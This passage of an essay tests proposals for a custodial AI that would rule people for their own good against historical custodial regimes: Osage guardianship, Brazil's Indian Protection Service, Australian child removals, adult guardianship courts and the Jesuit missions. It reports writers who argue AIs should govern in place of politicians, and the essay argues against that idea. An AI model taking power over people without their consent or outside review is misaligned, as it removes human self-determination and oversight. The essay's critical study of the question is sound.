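Supervision did not greatly change when most African territories became free. Togo became independent in April 1960, and Dahomey, the unsupervised neighbour Bunche had compared it with, followed in August. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, far sooner than the UN mission had suggested, and the British colonies of Uganda and Kenya followed within two years. France had lost a war in Indochina and was fighting another in Algeria, while Britain had fought a costly war against rebels in Kenya. Both had come to think they would lose more by staying than by leaving.

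That change of interest explains the timing better than supervision does, but resistance by colonised people had helped to cause the change. The comparison may also understate what the UN achieved, because reforms in supervised territories encouraged people in neighbouring territories to demand the same. In Togo, supervision affected who came to power. Where the ruling state was determined to stay, as in South West Africa, supervisors gave its opponents legal arguments and allies but could not remove it.

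The last trusteeship, over the Pacific islands of Palau, ended in 1994. Palauans had adopted a constitution that banned nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of voters approved them. The United States offered self-government and aid in an agreement that conflicted with the ban, because it wanted access for its nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. Between 1983 and 1990 Palauans voted on versions of this agreement seven times. A majority approved it every time, but never three-quarters. They then amended the constitution so that a simple majority was enough, and approved the agreement in 1993. The three-quarters rule had delayed an agreement most voters wanted, at least on the terms available. But they could not end the trusteeship by their vote alone, because the 1947 trusteeship agreement required American consent.

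## How much of the harm came from bad motives

Settlers wanted the Kiowa's grazing land, Queensland's government wanted the interest on its workers' savings, and the United States wanted somewhere to test hydrogen bombs. Defenders of custodial AI can reply that greed ruined these regimes and that developers could build a machine without it. In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) asks why, if researchers solve alignment, AIs should only advise politicians, whose biases and self-interest get in the way of good government. Bentham's Bulldog expects that virtuous AIs trying to act morally wouldn't "sleepwalk into doing obviously evil things". If these writers are right, wards should have fared much better under custodians who had little to gain from them.

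### Why a custodian's word is not enough

Almost every custodian claims to care about its wards, and so did the defenders of American slavery. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), the Virginia lawyer George Fitzhugh compared slaves to children who needed a parent and called them "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". He argued that a Northern factory owner could dismiss a sick worker and let him starve, while a master had to feed his slaves in childhood, illness and old age.

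Fitzhugh's defense of slavery has the same form as the welfare argument. He was right that many factory workers lived in terrible conditions. But slaveholders sold children away from their parents, and when the Civil War gave enslaved people a chance to leave, hundreds of thousands fled to the Union army.

A claim that both Fitzhugh and an honest nurse could make doesn't help us decide which of them to trust. We can learn more from what a custodian gained from its wards and how its officials explained their decisions to one another.

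### Guardians of rich landowners in Oklahoma

Oil made the Osage of northern Oklahoma some of the richest people in the world by the 1920s. Congress had divided their land among them in 1906 but left the oil and gas in common ownership. Each enrolled member had a *headright*, an equal share of the income, which the Interior Department paid out quarterly. In 1925 the quarterly payments averaged about $3,350.

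Two authorities could judge whether an Osage adult was able to manage this money. If the Secretary of the Interior certified her as competent, she received her whole share. Separately, a county court could declare her incompetent and appoint a guardian over her property. Under a 1921 law, an adult with neither a certificate nor a guardian received up to $1,000 a quarter, and the department invested the rest for her. If she had a guardian, the department paid him instead, and at first it read the law as giving him her entire share. So when a court found a woman incompetent, her guardian could receive more of her money than she had been allowed to draw herself.

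The department tried to limit the damage. It told the guardian of Rosa Lasley, whom the county court had declared incompetent in 1919, to put her income into government bonds or bank deposits, and stopped paying it to him when he refused. In *Work v. Lynn* (1924, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to no more than $1,000 a quarter, but that only the county court could tell him how to invest it. *Murder. Greed. Conspiracy. What really happened in Osage County?* (Blakemore, 2023) repeats the historian Dennis McAuliffe's estimate that 600 guardians took $8 million of their wards' surplus income in three years.

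The wards' safety therefore depended on the county courts. Similar courts controlled the estates of many Choctaw, Creek and other landowners in eastern Oklahoma. Early in 1924, three investigators published *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, a report on how this control worked in practice. One of them was Gertrude Bonnin, a Yankton Dakota writer who used the name Zitkala-Sa.

She attended a hearing about Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee widow who had inherited one and a half headrights. Roberts's guardian, L. T. Hill, owed her $75 a week but often told her she had no money. He made her shop at his own store, where he charged her full price for blankets with holes in them. He also bought her an expensive car and billed her $2,750 for eight months of petrol, which his father-in-law sold. When she moved to another county to live with her parents, Hill seized the car and her furniture, and published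 a notice warning people not to give her credit. When her baby fell ill, Hill refused to send money, and the baby died. At the hearing, Hill's lawyer was the former judge who had appointed him and approved the petrol bill. The court dismissed Roberts's case within half an hour.

Ledcie Stechi, a Choctaw child, inherited oil land. Her guardian, who owned a bank, allowed her and her grandmother $15 a month in credit at a shop, and tried to sell ten acres valued at $90,000 for $2,000. When she came to town in April 1923, she had malaria and weighed about 47 pounds. She gained eleven pounds in five weeks of treatment. The guardian then demanded her back, and she died that August. Her grandmother asked to have the body examined, but he refused.

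Some people killed for headrights. At least 60 Osage were murdered or disappeared between 1921 and 1925. Ernest Burkhart helped his uncle, the cattleman William Hale, kill members of Burkhart's wife's family for their oil money. A page from the National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders, Register of Guardians* lists Burkhart as the guardian of the couple's children.

Zitkala-Sa wanted to shock Congress, so her cases are not typical, and some guardians were honest. The government sued three brothers named Drummond for defrauding their Osage ward, Myron Bangs. A federal judge found that they had used the guardianship to protect the orphan's land from his mother's last husband, according to a Bloomberg story reposted by NASGA (2022), a group that campaigns against guardian abuse. The county's guardianship files are still sealed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In Trust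 Episode 4*, so nobody can say how common honest guardians were. Bad guardians were not rare, though. In one year, federal lawyers in eastern Oklahoma issued 4,470 citations to delinquent guardians, and 1,762 of those guardians left their posts as a result.

Selfishness explains nearly all of this harm. Any honest guardian could have fed Stechi from her income. Zitkala-Sa wanted Congress to restore federal authority over the local courts, not to abolish custody, and she praised the federal superintendent of the Osage for his scrupulous accounts. She also had reason to fear for wards with no protection. Men working for an oil company had kidnapped Millie Naharkey, an eighteen-year-old heiress, and got her to sign away land worth $150,000 for $1,000.

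The title page of the House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924) states that the House held hearings because of the report. In February 1925, Congress required the Secretary of the Interior's approval before a court could appoint a guardian for most Osage. Wards then depended more on a federal custodian that had less to gain by robbing them, which made theft harder, but federal officials had their own failings. In 2011 the government paid the Osage Nation $380 million to settle complaints about how it had managed the nation's assets.

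### Brazil's Indian Protection Service

Cândido Rondon, who founded Brazil's Indian Protection Service in 1910, was an army officer with indigenous ancestors. He had spent years building telegraph lines through the interior, and his rule for meeting hostile peoples was to die if necessary but never to kill. When Nambikwara archers shot at him in 1907, he forbade his men to take revenge. At about that time, the director of São Paulo's museum publicly suggested that the state exterminate the Kaingang, who were resisting a railway across their land.

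Rondon's methods were far better than that, but they still led to many deaths. In 1912, the Service used gifts and patience to make peace with the Kaingang of São Paulo. Within a few years, measles and influenza had killed a large part of the group, much as epidemics had emptied towns in the Jesuit missions. The anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro, who worked for the Service, estimated that 87 of the 230 peoples known in Brazil in 1900 had disappeared by 1957. Violence and the loss of land contributed, but Ribeiro thought disease was a major cause.

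The Service also became corrupt. A law of 1928 made it the legal guardian of its wards, so its agents managed their land and labour and normally represented them in legal matters. Governments after 1930 gave it little money, and it came to rely on income from the posts' timber, cattle and rents. An agent at a remote post could lease his wards' land to a rancher and keep the payment, and the wards would have had to complain through his agency. *Ações e práticas do Serviço de Proteção aos Índios* (Rodrigues, 2017) also examines the army's influence on the Service and on the agency that followed it.

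In 1967 the public prosecutor Jader de Figueiredo Correia led an inquiry that covered more than 16,000 kilometres and over 130 posts. Its 7,000-page report listed hundreds of alleged crimes, including torture, rape and enslavement. Watts writes in *Brazil's lost report into genocide surfaces after 40 years* that an agency meant to improve indigenous people's lives had often helped to rob them of land or kill them "with guns or poison". Landowners took part, but the inquiry attributed the worst crimes to the Service itself, according to The World's *Re-Discovered Report Details Brazil’s ‘Extermination’ of its Indigenous Peoples* (2013).

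The abuses described in the Figueiredo report went back to the 1940s, when Rondon, the Service's founder, was still alive. He was a national hero and chaired a council that advised the government on indigenous affairs. If he could not prevent the Service's abuses during his lifetime, his good intentions were a poor guarantee of its conduct after his death in 1958.

Brazil's military government replaced the Service with a new agency, Funai, in December 1967. The government ignored Figueiredo's demand that it dismiss 33 officials and suspend 17, according to Latin America Bureau's *Figueiredo Report Discovered*, and his report went missing for more than forty years. Funai remained the legal guardian of indigenous people and kept making contact with isolated groups, often ahead of new roads.

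In 1973 Cláudio and Orlando Villas-Bôas, two brothers who had devoted their careers to protecting indigenous people, made contact with the Panará because a highway was about to cross Panará land. Disease killed most of the group within two years, and officials flew the 79 survivors to a reserve. The brothers did not want the land, and they feared that road workers would otherwise reach the Panará first. But by 1973 everyone in their profession knew that contact spread deadly disease. Their good intentions could not offset the government's decision to route the highway through Panará land.

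Deaths like these changed the minds of Funai's field officers. In 1987 some of them, including Sydney Possuelo, persuaded the agency to stop seeking contact with isolated peoples and to protect the land around them instead. The 1988 constitution recognised indigenous peoples' customs and land rights, let them sue in their own names and dropped the aim of absorbing them into the rest of society. This ended the constitutional basis for tutelage, although a 1973 statute that provided for it was not repealed.

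The change of policy partly supports the correction premise, because people inside the custodian found the error and helped to fix it. But the change took 77 years and came too late for many peoples. Isolated groups cannot formally give or refuse consent, so Funai treats fleeing from outsiders or shooting arrows as a refusal. The state still has power over these groups, but uses it to keep loggers and miners out and does not try to run their lives. In this respect it resembles a night-watchman AI more than a custodian that arranges its wards' happiness.

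### The removal of Aboriginal children in Australia

A. O. Neville, the official who could not understand why anyone would scorn an exemption certificate, was Western Australia's Chief Protector of Aborigines from 1915 to 1940. State law made him the legal guardian of Aboriginal children, and he used this power to take many children of mixed descent from their parents. OERu's *Who are the Stolen Generations?* describes him as a key architect of "biological absorption", a policy he defended roughly as follows:

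1. People of mixed descent lived in poverty at the edges of towns because white people would not accept them.
2. Their numbers were growing, while Aboriginal people with no white ancestors were dying out.
3. If people of mixed descent married white people, their descendants would look white within a few generations and would no longer suffer from prejudice.
4. Few would do this without pressure, so the state had to take the children early, train them for work and control whom they married.

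In a 1947 book, Neville compared the policy to an operation "for the good of the patient, and probably against the patient's will". He was right about the poverty and the prejudice, but wrong that Aboriginal people without white ancestors were dying out. His solution also tried to get rid of the people who suffered from white people's prejudice instead of addressing the prejudice itself.

White households gained cheap servants from the policy, but Neville gained little beyond his salary and authority. He complained for years that the state gave his department too little money. A royal commissioner who saw his settlement at Moore River in 1934 called it a "woeful spectacle". More money from parliament could have prevented some of the hunger and illness there, but it could not have made up for a child's loss of their parents.

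Other states and territories removed children too. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Bringing Them Home* (1997), the report of a national inquiry, estimated that officials removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from 1910 to 1970. Many witnesses described beatings, sexual abuse and unpaid work. Others had kind foster parents but lost their families and languages. One person from Victoria wrote that "the stolen years that are worth more than any treasure are irrecoverable," in testimony at the start of the Australian Human Rights Commission's online edition, *Bringing them Home* (2012).

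The inquiry concluded that the removals amounted to genocide because they aimed to make Aboriginal people disappear as a distinct group. It held that officials could be guilty of genocide even if they also believed they were helping the children.

### The dispute over motives and numbers

Keith Windschuttle, a conservative historian, rejected that conclusion in 2009. He argued that officials removed most of the children because they were orphans, neglected or in danger, or because they needed schooling or training. Using surviving records, he counted about 8,250 removals. Robert Manne, who defended the inquiry's main findings but thought its upper estimate too high, put the number at 20,000 to 25,000. He relied mainly on a 1994 survey in which about a tenth of Indigenous adults over a certain age said they had been taken from their natural families. The historian Peter Read estimated 50,000.

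Windschuttle's count is probably too low, because officials lost many records and never made others. Manne's estimate may include children whom officials would have removed whatever their race, because the survey did not separate forced removals from cases in which parents had agreed or a court had found real neglect.

Critics of the inquiry also point out that international bodies promoted assimilation until at least the 1960s, and that Aboriginal leaders in southern Australia wanted to join white society. But those leaders were asking for equal rights, such as the vote and fair wages, which did not mean they agreed to give up their children.

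Courts have reached different conclusions about individual cases. In 2000 a federal judge found no evidence of a general policy of removing mixed-descent children in the Northern Territory regardless of their circumstances, and rejected the claims of two people whom officials had removed. In 2007 a South Australian judge awarded A$525,000 to Bruce Trevorrow. Neighbours had taken him to hospital with a stomach illness, and in January 1958, when he was thirteen months old, officials placed him with a foster family, which the state had no legal power to do. When his mother wrote to ask when he could come home, an official replied that he was making good progress but still needed treatment, although he was already living with the foster family.

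The official who wrote that letter may have thought Trevorrow was better off where he was. If so, her good intentions made it easier for her to lie. His mother had the strongest reason to question the decision, but she could not do so while she believed he was still in hospital.

The dispute over motives matters less to the knowledge premise than either side might expect, because the more sincere the officials were, the harder it is to blame the mistaken removals on greed. Some removals did rescue children, and courts take white children from dangerous homes too. But in several states, the law let officials take Aboriginal children without proving neglect to a court, so nobody tested their beliefs about a family before they acted.

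### What would remain without selfishness

Giving each motive a percentage would be false precision. Greed explains almost everything that Zitkala-Sa documented in Oklahoma and most of the crimes in the Figueiredo report. It also explains some of the abuse of removed children, whose employers and institutions profited from their work. A custodian with no desire for money, land or sex would have spared these people a great deal of harm, and defenders of custodial AI are right to count this in its favour.

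Removing selfishness would not have prevented the epidemics that followed peaceful contact in Brazil, which may well have killed more people than the Service's corrupt agents did. The early epidemics are weaker evidence against the knowledge premise because nobody then had good means of stopping them. By the 1970s, doctors had vaccines and decades of experience, but the Panará died largely because the state would not delay a road. Neville's policy would have been almost the same without selfishness, and so would much of the campaign to fit contraceptive coils in Greenland, where doctors thought they were helping.

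An honest founder is not enough to satisfy the goodwill premise. Rondon's Service lost its purpose because its agents controlled valuable property and the people they harmed could not remove them. In Oklahoma, the same kind of control attracted people who became guardians for the money. Control of a custodial AI would attract such people too, even if the AI had no self-interested goals.

Neville is the harder case for the knowledge premise. Better statistics would have shown him that Aboriginal people were not dying out, but not that it was wrong to want them to disappear, because that was a mistake about what was good for them. Bentham's Bulldog would say that a morally wiser AI would not make this mistake. That may be true, but he also concedes that thinking about morality does not guarantee doing right, and Neville thought about his wards' good for twenty-five years. Aboriginal mothers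 who hid their children in the bush, or darkened the children's skin with charcoal so that officials would pass them over, had already shown him what he was getting wrong.

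## Custody where the difference in ability is real

Most colonial custodians believed that their wards could not run their own affairs, and many were wrong. A superintelligence would have a better claim to custody, because it might understand medicine, money and war far better than any person. The nearest human comparison is an adult who has lost, or never had, some of the abilities that other adults rely on. Almost everyone agrees that somebody should sometimes decide for a man with advanced dementia who gives his bank details to anyone who calls. Courts have long experience in arranging this. Oklahoma's guardians of Native landowners abused the same kind of office, but many of their wards had lost no abilities.

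### How a court appoints a guardian

Each American state has its own law. OPPAGA, the research office of Florida's legislature, describes that state's procedure in OPPAGA's *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025):

1. Any competent adult may ask the court to find someone incapacitated, and must give reasons.
2. The court appoints a lawyer for that person and a committee of three, including a doctor, to examine them.
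3. A judge holds a hearing 10 to 30 days after the committee reports.
4. If the judge finds the person incapacitated, the court lists the rights it is removing and appoints a guardian.
5. The guardian reports to the court within 60 days and then every year.

A *limited* guardian takes over only what the ward cannot do, such as managing investments, while a *plenary*, or full, guardian takes over every decision that the law lets one person make for another. A ward typically loses the power to sign contracts, vote, marry, sell a house or decide on medical treatment, according to GAO's *Guardianships* (2010). Nearly all states call guardianship a last resort, yet judges seldom limit it. In Virginia, 96 per cent of guardianships granted from 2015 to 2021 were full, according to the Center for American Progress' *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans*, which advocates abolishing guardianship.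 An earlier study cited in *Understanding the Gap* found limited orders in fewer than a tenth of cases.

In a guardianship case, the judge has to decide only whether a person can manage their own affairs. A retired cook does not lose control of his savings because his daughter, an accountant, would manage them better. Under Virginia's statute, poor judgement alone does not prove incapacity, so the law protects people's freedom to make bad decisions. By this standard, the arrival of a far more intelligent machine would not make anyone a ward, because people would be no less able than before.

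However, what people can manage depends on their surroundings. A woman who ran her household on cash for fifty years may start to fail at it when her bank closes its branches. If machines made finance and politics too complicated for anyone to follow, as Harari fears, most adults might fall below the threshold. A custodial AI could then justify its power by pointing to helplessness that AI had caused, as the United States did with the tribes it had weakened.

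### Best interests and substituted judgement

Guardians decide either by the *best-interests* standard, choosing whatever would be best for the ward, or by *substituted judgement*, choosing what the ward would have chosen. Suppose a lifelong Jehovah's Witness with dementia needs a blood transfusion to survive. A guardian who looked only at her health would agree to it, and one who followed her past convictions would refuse.

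Substituted judgement comes closer to respecting self-determination, but it offers little help with someone who has had a profound disability since birth and has made no earlier choices to follow. Surrogates also often guess wrong. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients and the people who would decide for them separately answered questions about imaginary medical situations. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. Most presumably had goodwill and had known the patient for years, so this is good evidence that neither is enough to satisfy the knowledge premise. A machine that had read all of a patient's letters might predict better. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because the patients could still answer, and a custodian that no longer had to ask would lose that check.

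People can avoid some of this guesswork by signing a document that names a decision-maker in advance. *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* (University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation, 2026), which reports on a new hospital study, urges them to name one. They then choose a custodian while they are still able to refuse one, and can change the choice as long as they remain capable.

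### How wards fare

Nobody knows how many Americans have guardians. The usual estimate of 1.3 million rests on figures from a few states. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) concluded that the extent of abuse was unknown because courts could not reliably count guardians, wards or cases of abuse. Erica Wood, a lawyer who has studied guardianship for the American Bar Association, thinks most guardians protect their wards, but calls guardianship both a solution for elder abuse and a source of it.

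The best-documented cases are the worst ones. In 2010 GAO examined 20 cases in which a court or agency had found the guardian guilty or liable. These guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 wards. In Missouri, a former taxi driver embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer and exotic dancers. County workers found the old man in the guardian's filthy basement, wearing a nappy. In 12 of the 20 cases, courts failed to supervise the guardian after the appointment. GAO investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under two invented identities, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number. All four states accepted them. GAO chose the 20 cases for their seriousness, so they do not show how often guardians steal.

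More recent audits show how little some courts know about their wards. In fiscal year 2025, Texas auditors reviewed 7,590 guardianship files, mostly from 22 counties that had done badly before. They recommended closing 2,921 and found that 474 of the wards had died. About a third of the 4,669 cases still active lacked legally required reports or accounts, according to the Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Missing accounts do not prove theft, but a court cannot be checking how a ward is treated if it does not know that the ward has died.

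Florida has tried to build a statewide database, with mixed results. OPPAGA could identify the guardian in only 56 per cent of 6,478 active cases with professional guardians. Within that group, 40 per cent of wards shared their guardian with more than 30 others, and one guardian had 275. The law requires quarterly visits to each ward, which would mean 1,100 visits a year for that guardian and any staff. *Six-Month Follow-up to Auditor General Report No. 2025-092* (Faraj, 2025) recorded that the state office that regulates these guardians had no effective way to monitor the private ones, and that three of the seven audit findings still open in July 2025 repeated criticisms from 2020. The Miami Herald reported that the office's routine oversight had consisted of an optional questionnaire for guardians.

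Court guardianship has more means of correction than almost any colonial regime had, so these failures are evidence against the correction premise even where an outside authority exists. They also suggest a use for AI that doesn't require handing it control. A program could audit every account and flag every missed visit, while judges kept the power to act on its findings.

It is harder to learn whether wards do better than they would have without a guardian. *Impact of Legal Protection on Life-Support Interventions and 3-Month Mortality* compares 266 adults under legal protection in one French intensive-care unit with patients of similar age who made their own decisions. About 33 per cent of the protected patients died within three months, against 39 per cent of the others, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for how ill they were. The protected patients received kidney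 support about half as often. The comparison is somewhat reassuring about survival, but it cannot show whether anyone made the choices these patients wanted.

The Michigan researchers followed patients over 60 for whom a hospital had sought guardians between 2019 and 2024. Of the 211 who were given a guardian, nearly half got a professional they had never met. The campaigner Kornicki (2026) writes in *The Hospital Pipeline* that nearly all the patients had come from their own homes and only 20 per cent went back. Michigan Medicine's *Court appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* stresses how vulnerable these patients were, especially those with professional guardians. Without a comparison group of similar patients who had no guardian, nobody can tell how many could safely have gone home.

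### Getting rights back

A ward who recovers, or never needed a guardian, can ask the court to restore some or all of her rights. Few succeed. From 2015 to 2021, Virginia's courts granted more than 4,000 guardianships and restored the rights of ten people. In 2017, Wood, Pamela Teaster and Jenica Cassidy gathered the first multistate data on restoration for the ABA Commission on Law and Aging's *Restoration of Rights in Adult Guardianship Research & Recommendations*, and found 275 cases in four states over three years.

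Guardianship covers people with dementia, which rarely improves, but also people with brain injuries or mental illness, who may recover, and young adults who may learn to do more. Low numbers of restorations are therefore a concern. Many courts do not count restorations, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*, so nobody knows how many wards would qualify.

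The procedure discourages people under guardianship from asking for it to end. A person who asks usually has to prove that she is now capable, often with a doctor's evidence, although she may not control the money to pay for it. Her guardian may oppose her, and if she is doing well, a judge can take that as a sign that guardianship works. The singer Britney Spears recorded albums and performed for years in Las Vegas while her father controlled her fortune under a Californian conservatorship. In June 2021 she told the judge that she had not known she could ask for it to end, and that the people in charge of her would not let her have a contraceptive coil removed. The court ended the conservatorship that November, after thirteen years.

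The Fourth National Guardianship Summit, a meeting of specialists held in 2021, recommended that states make restoration of a right available as soon as possible after a court removes it. The National Council on Disability, which advises the federal government, wanted courts to remove fewer rights. The council found in *Beyond Guardianship* (2018) that courts overuse guardianship and often deprive people of rights needlessly, according to the Center for Parent Information and Resources' *Independent Living*. The council titled its announcement *NCD Report Examines “Civil Death” of the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2018), using an old legal term for the status of convicts whom the law treated as dead.

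### Helping people decide

Jenny Hatch, a young Virginia woman with Down syndrome, worked in a thrift shop and wanted to live with the friends who employed her. Her mother and stepfather asked a court to make them her guardians, and she spent months in group homes against her wishes. In August 2013 the judge instead appointed the friends as guardians, for one year only, and told them to help her learn to make her own decisions.

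In *supported decision-making*, a supporter explains a lease, goes along to the doctor or talks through what might go wrong, and the person then decides. A large difference in ability therefore does not have to lead to custody. An AI could give the same help to anyone, provided it did not steer them so skilfully that it was in effect making their decisions.

Article 12 of the 2006 United Nations disability convention recognises that disabled people have *legal capacity*, the power to make decisions that the law will enforce, on an equal basis with everyone else. Countries that joined must give them access to the support they need to use that power. The National Council on Disability takes this to include people who need a great deal of support. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention told governments to abolish guardianship. If nobody can find out what a person wants, it said,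 others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not their best interests. Canada had already reserved the right to keep substitute decision-makers. The United States signed the convention, but in 2012 the Senate fell five votes short of ratifying it.

Three countries have rewritten their laws along these lines:

- *Peru* abolished guardianship for most disabled adults in 2018 and let them appoint supporters before a notary or a judge. It kept guardianship for some groups, including habitual drunkards and people in a coma who had appointed nobody.
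- *Colombia* ended guardianship for disabled adults in 2019. A support agreement lasts at most five years, and judges had until August 2024 to review older guardianships.
- *Spain* replaced guardianship in 2021 with support that courts must normally review every three years. A judge may let the supporter decide for the person only in exceptional cases.

In the United States, 39 states recognise supported decision-making agreements, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview*. A Senate bill introduced in March 2026 would make such support the default alternative to guardianship, but it had not advanced, according to congress.wiki's *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026).

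There is little evidence about results. In 2013, Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell found almost no data on how supporters and the people they help reach decisions. A Massachusetts pilot that began the next year followed nine people, who grew more confident and made more decisions themselves. They were volunteers with supporters they trusted, and the pilot had no comparison group. Organisers of Australian pilots had trouble finding supporters for people who had no friends or relatives to ask, and those are often the people for whom courts appoint professional guardians. The national reforms changed the law for everybody at once, so it is hard to know how people would have fared under the old law.

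VOR (2018), an American group that mainly represents families of people with severe and profound intellectual disabilities, objected to *Beyond Guardianship*. It argued that self-determination, as people generally understand it, is "largely unattainable" for people with such disabilities. A man who cannot speak, sign or understand a question cannot choose a surgeon, however patiently his sister explains. If she interprets his will and decides for him, critics can fairly call her a guardian under another name. Legislators in Peru and Colombia partly conceded this in their reforms, which still let judges appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express any wish.

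Within a week of the new law taking effect, the Spanish Supreme Court faced a different problem. A man with a compulsive hoarding disorder had filled his home with rubbish and refused all help. He could express his wishes clearly, but the judges ordered support against his will, including cleaning, because they thought the disorder stopped him from seeing that he needed it. A custodian that may dismiss refusal as a symptom can override almost anyone, so much depends on who makes the diagnosis and who reviews it. In this case a court made the decision, under a law that required regular review.

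### Choice in care homes

Having choices may also be good for people's health. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that some of the frailty in care homes came from having nothing to decide. They tested this in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) at a home in Hamden, Connecticut. They picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents they were responsible for their own lives, and gave them choices and a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for them, and nurses watered the plants. Three weeks later, nurses' ratings suggested that 93 per cent of the residents they assessed on the fourth floor had improved, against 21 per cent on the second.

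Eighteen months after the experiment, 7 of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. Rodin and Langer reported this in 1977 as a clear difference, but they had miscalculated, and a correction the next year called it only marginally significant. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so one good nurse or one outbreak of influenza could have produced the same result. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* also records only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) still listed longer life among the experiment's effects.

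In another experiment published in 1976, Richard Schulz tried to separate the effect of having control from the effect of knowing what to expect. He divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten and sent students to visit three of the groups for about two months. The first group decided when the visitors came and how long they stayed, the second had no say but knew the times in advance, and the third got no warning. People in the first two groups were healthier and more active at the end than the rest, but the first group did no better than the second. This supports the value premise a little, because a custodian that told its wards what it was going to do might give them much of the benefit of control without giving up any power. With only ten people in each group, though, Schulz could easily have missed a real difference between control and advance notice.

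Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits ended. The groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed much the same. Other writers have cited this as evidence that giving people control and then taking it away is worse than never giving it. For anyone planning a trial handover or trial release, the finding is only a weak warning, because the residents who had only been given notice of visits also declined, so loss of control cannot be the whole explanation.

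A smaller experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, found that residents whom staff encouraged to make choices felt more competent and thought better of themselves than a comparison group of 14. None of these experiments compared custody with self-rule. The administrator in Hamden granted the choices and could have withdrawn them, so her residents were in the same position as Pettit's slave with the kindly master. If choices about plants and film nights did improve their health, a custodial AI could offer those choices too.

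### Childhood

Nearly everyone accepts that parents can decide for small children without any finding of incapacity. Small children could not survive otherwise, and they take over more decisions as they grow. In England, since a 1985 House of Lords ruling, a child under sixteen who fully understands a medical treatment can consent to it.

Custody of children prepares them for adult life and usually ends at eighteen, but custody under an AI could last for people's whole adult lives. Parents are also subject to laws they do not control. A teacher who sees bruises can call a social worker, and a judge can take the child away, but no judge would have authority over a custodial AI.

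Most parents love their children, and nobody knows whether an AI could feel anything similar for people. The proposal for a superintelligent parent assumes the AI would at least behave as if it did. But some parents who love their children still harm them, out of ignorance, exhaustion or a sincere belief that children should be beaten, and the law does not accept love as a defence.

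## Measured effects of custody and self-government on health, schooling and income

Residents of the Connecticut care home gained a say over plants and film nights. Economists and psychologists have also tried to measure what happens to whole peoples when a custodian controls, or stops controlling, much larger parts of their lives. Most studies of places where a custodian ruled long ago link custody to better outcomes, but most studies of communities that recently lost or gained control over their own affairs find better outcomes under self-government.

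### Life in the Jesuit missions

The Jesuits founded their first Guaraní mission in 1609 and eventually ran thirty, in what are now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. Their population grew from 40,000 in the early 1640s to more than 140,000 in the early 1730s, according to *The Missions of Paraguay* (Livi-Bacci and Maeder, 2004). A couple of priests could not run a town of several thousand people alone, so they relied on Guaraní clan chiefs. Families worked their own plots for food and supplied labour for communal projects, according to *Jesuits in Spanish America before the Suppression* (Jackson, 2021). Boys and girls learned to read, write and do arithmetic, and adults learned crafts such as carving and embroidery.

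The priests also set out to end polygamy and break the influence of the shamans. In 1635 a shaman named Chemombe called for a return to the old ways and for the murder of a missionary. Attackers left the missionary for dead. Other Guaraní chased Chemombe into the mountains and captured him.

The Guaraní had a strong reason to side with the Jesuits, because slave raiders from São Paulo were hunting them. By one Spanish estimate, the raiders had enslaved more than 150,000 Guaraní in a single region. In 1641 a mission force of 2,000 men, some with guns, defeated the raiders at Mbororé, and the missions kept a militia from then on. *The Guarani and their Missions* (Vizcarra, 2017), a review of a book by the historian Julia Sarreal, describes her argument that the Guaraní used the missions to rebuild communities that disease and slavery had broken. If she is right, many of them chose custody,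 though the alternative was often slavery.

Spain expelled the Jesuits in 1767 and put civil administrators in charge of the Guaraní missions. By 1801 the missions' population had fallen from 88,796 to 45,637, according to Jackson's *The Post-Jesuit Expulsion Population of the Paraguay Missions, 1768-1803* (2008). Smallpox reportedly killed more than 5,000 people at one mission in 1771, but Jackson thinks that people leaving did more to empty the towns than disease did. Officials tried to bring the fugitives back, not always successfully. The decline therefore does not prove that the Guaraní had needed their old custodians.

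Vizcarra writes that skilled workers easily found jobs elsewhere, while those who stayed found it increasingly hard to get by. The missions had depended on subsidies and privileges from the Crown and the Jesuit order, and they lost these after 1767. But the people who stayed came under a new custodian, so their poverty is weak evidence of how they would have fared under self-rule.

### Schooling near the old missions

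*The Mission* (Valencia Caicedo, 2019) tested whether the Jesuits' teaching still made a difference 250 years later. It found that schooling was 10 to 15 per cent higher and incomes 10 per cent higher in areas where the Jesuits had worked. According to a 2017 draft of the paper, the comparison covered 578 municipalities at different distances from the nearest former mission. In the Brazilian part of the region, where people had about five years of schooling, municipalities 100 kilometres closer to a mission had about two-thirds of a year more.

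To test whether the Jesuits had simply picked better places, Valencia Caicedo looked at missions they had founded but abandoned early, mainly because of slave raids. He found no lasting advantage there, or near the missions of the Franciscans, who also wanted to convert the Guaraní but put less effort into schools and crafts. Both orders were custodians, so if Valencia Caicedo is right, the region gained from the Jesuits' teaching, and custody without much teaching left no such benefit.

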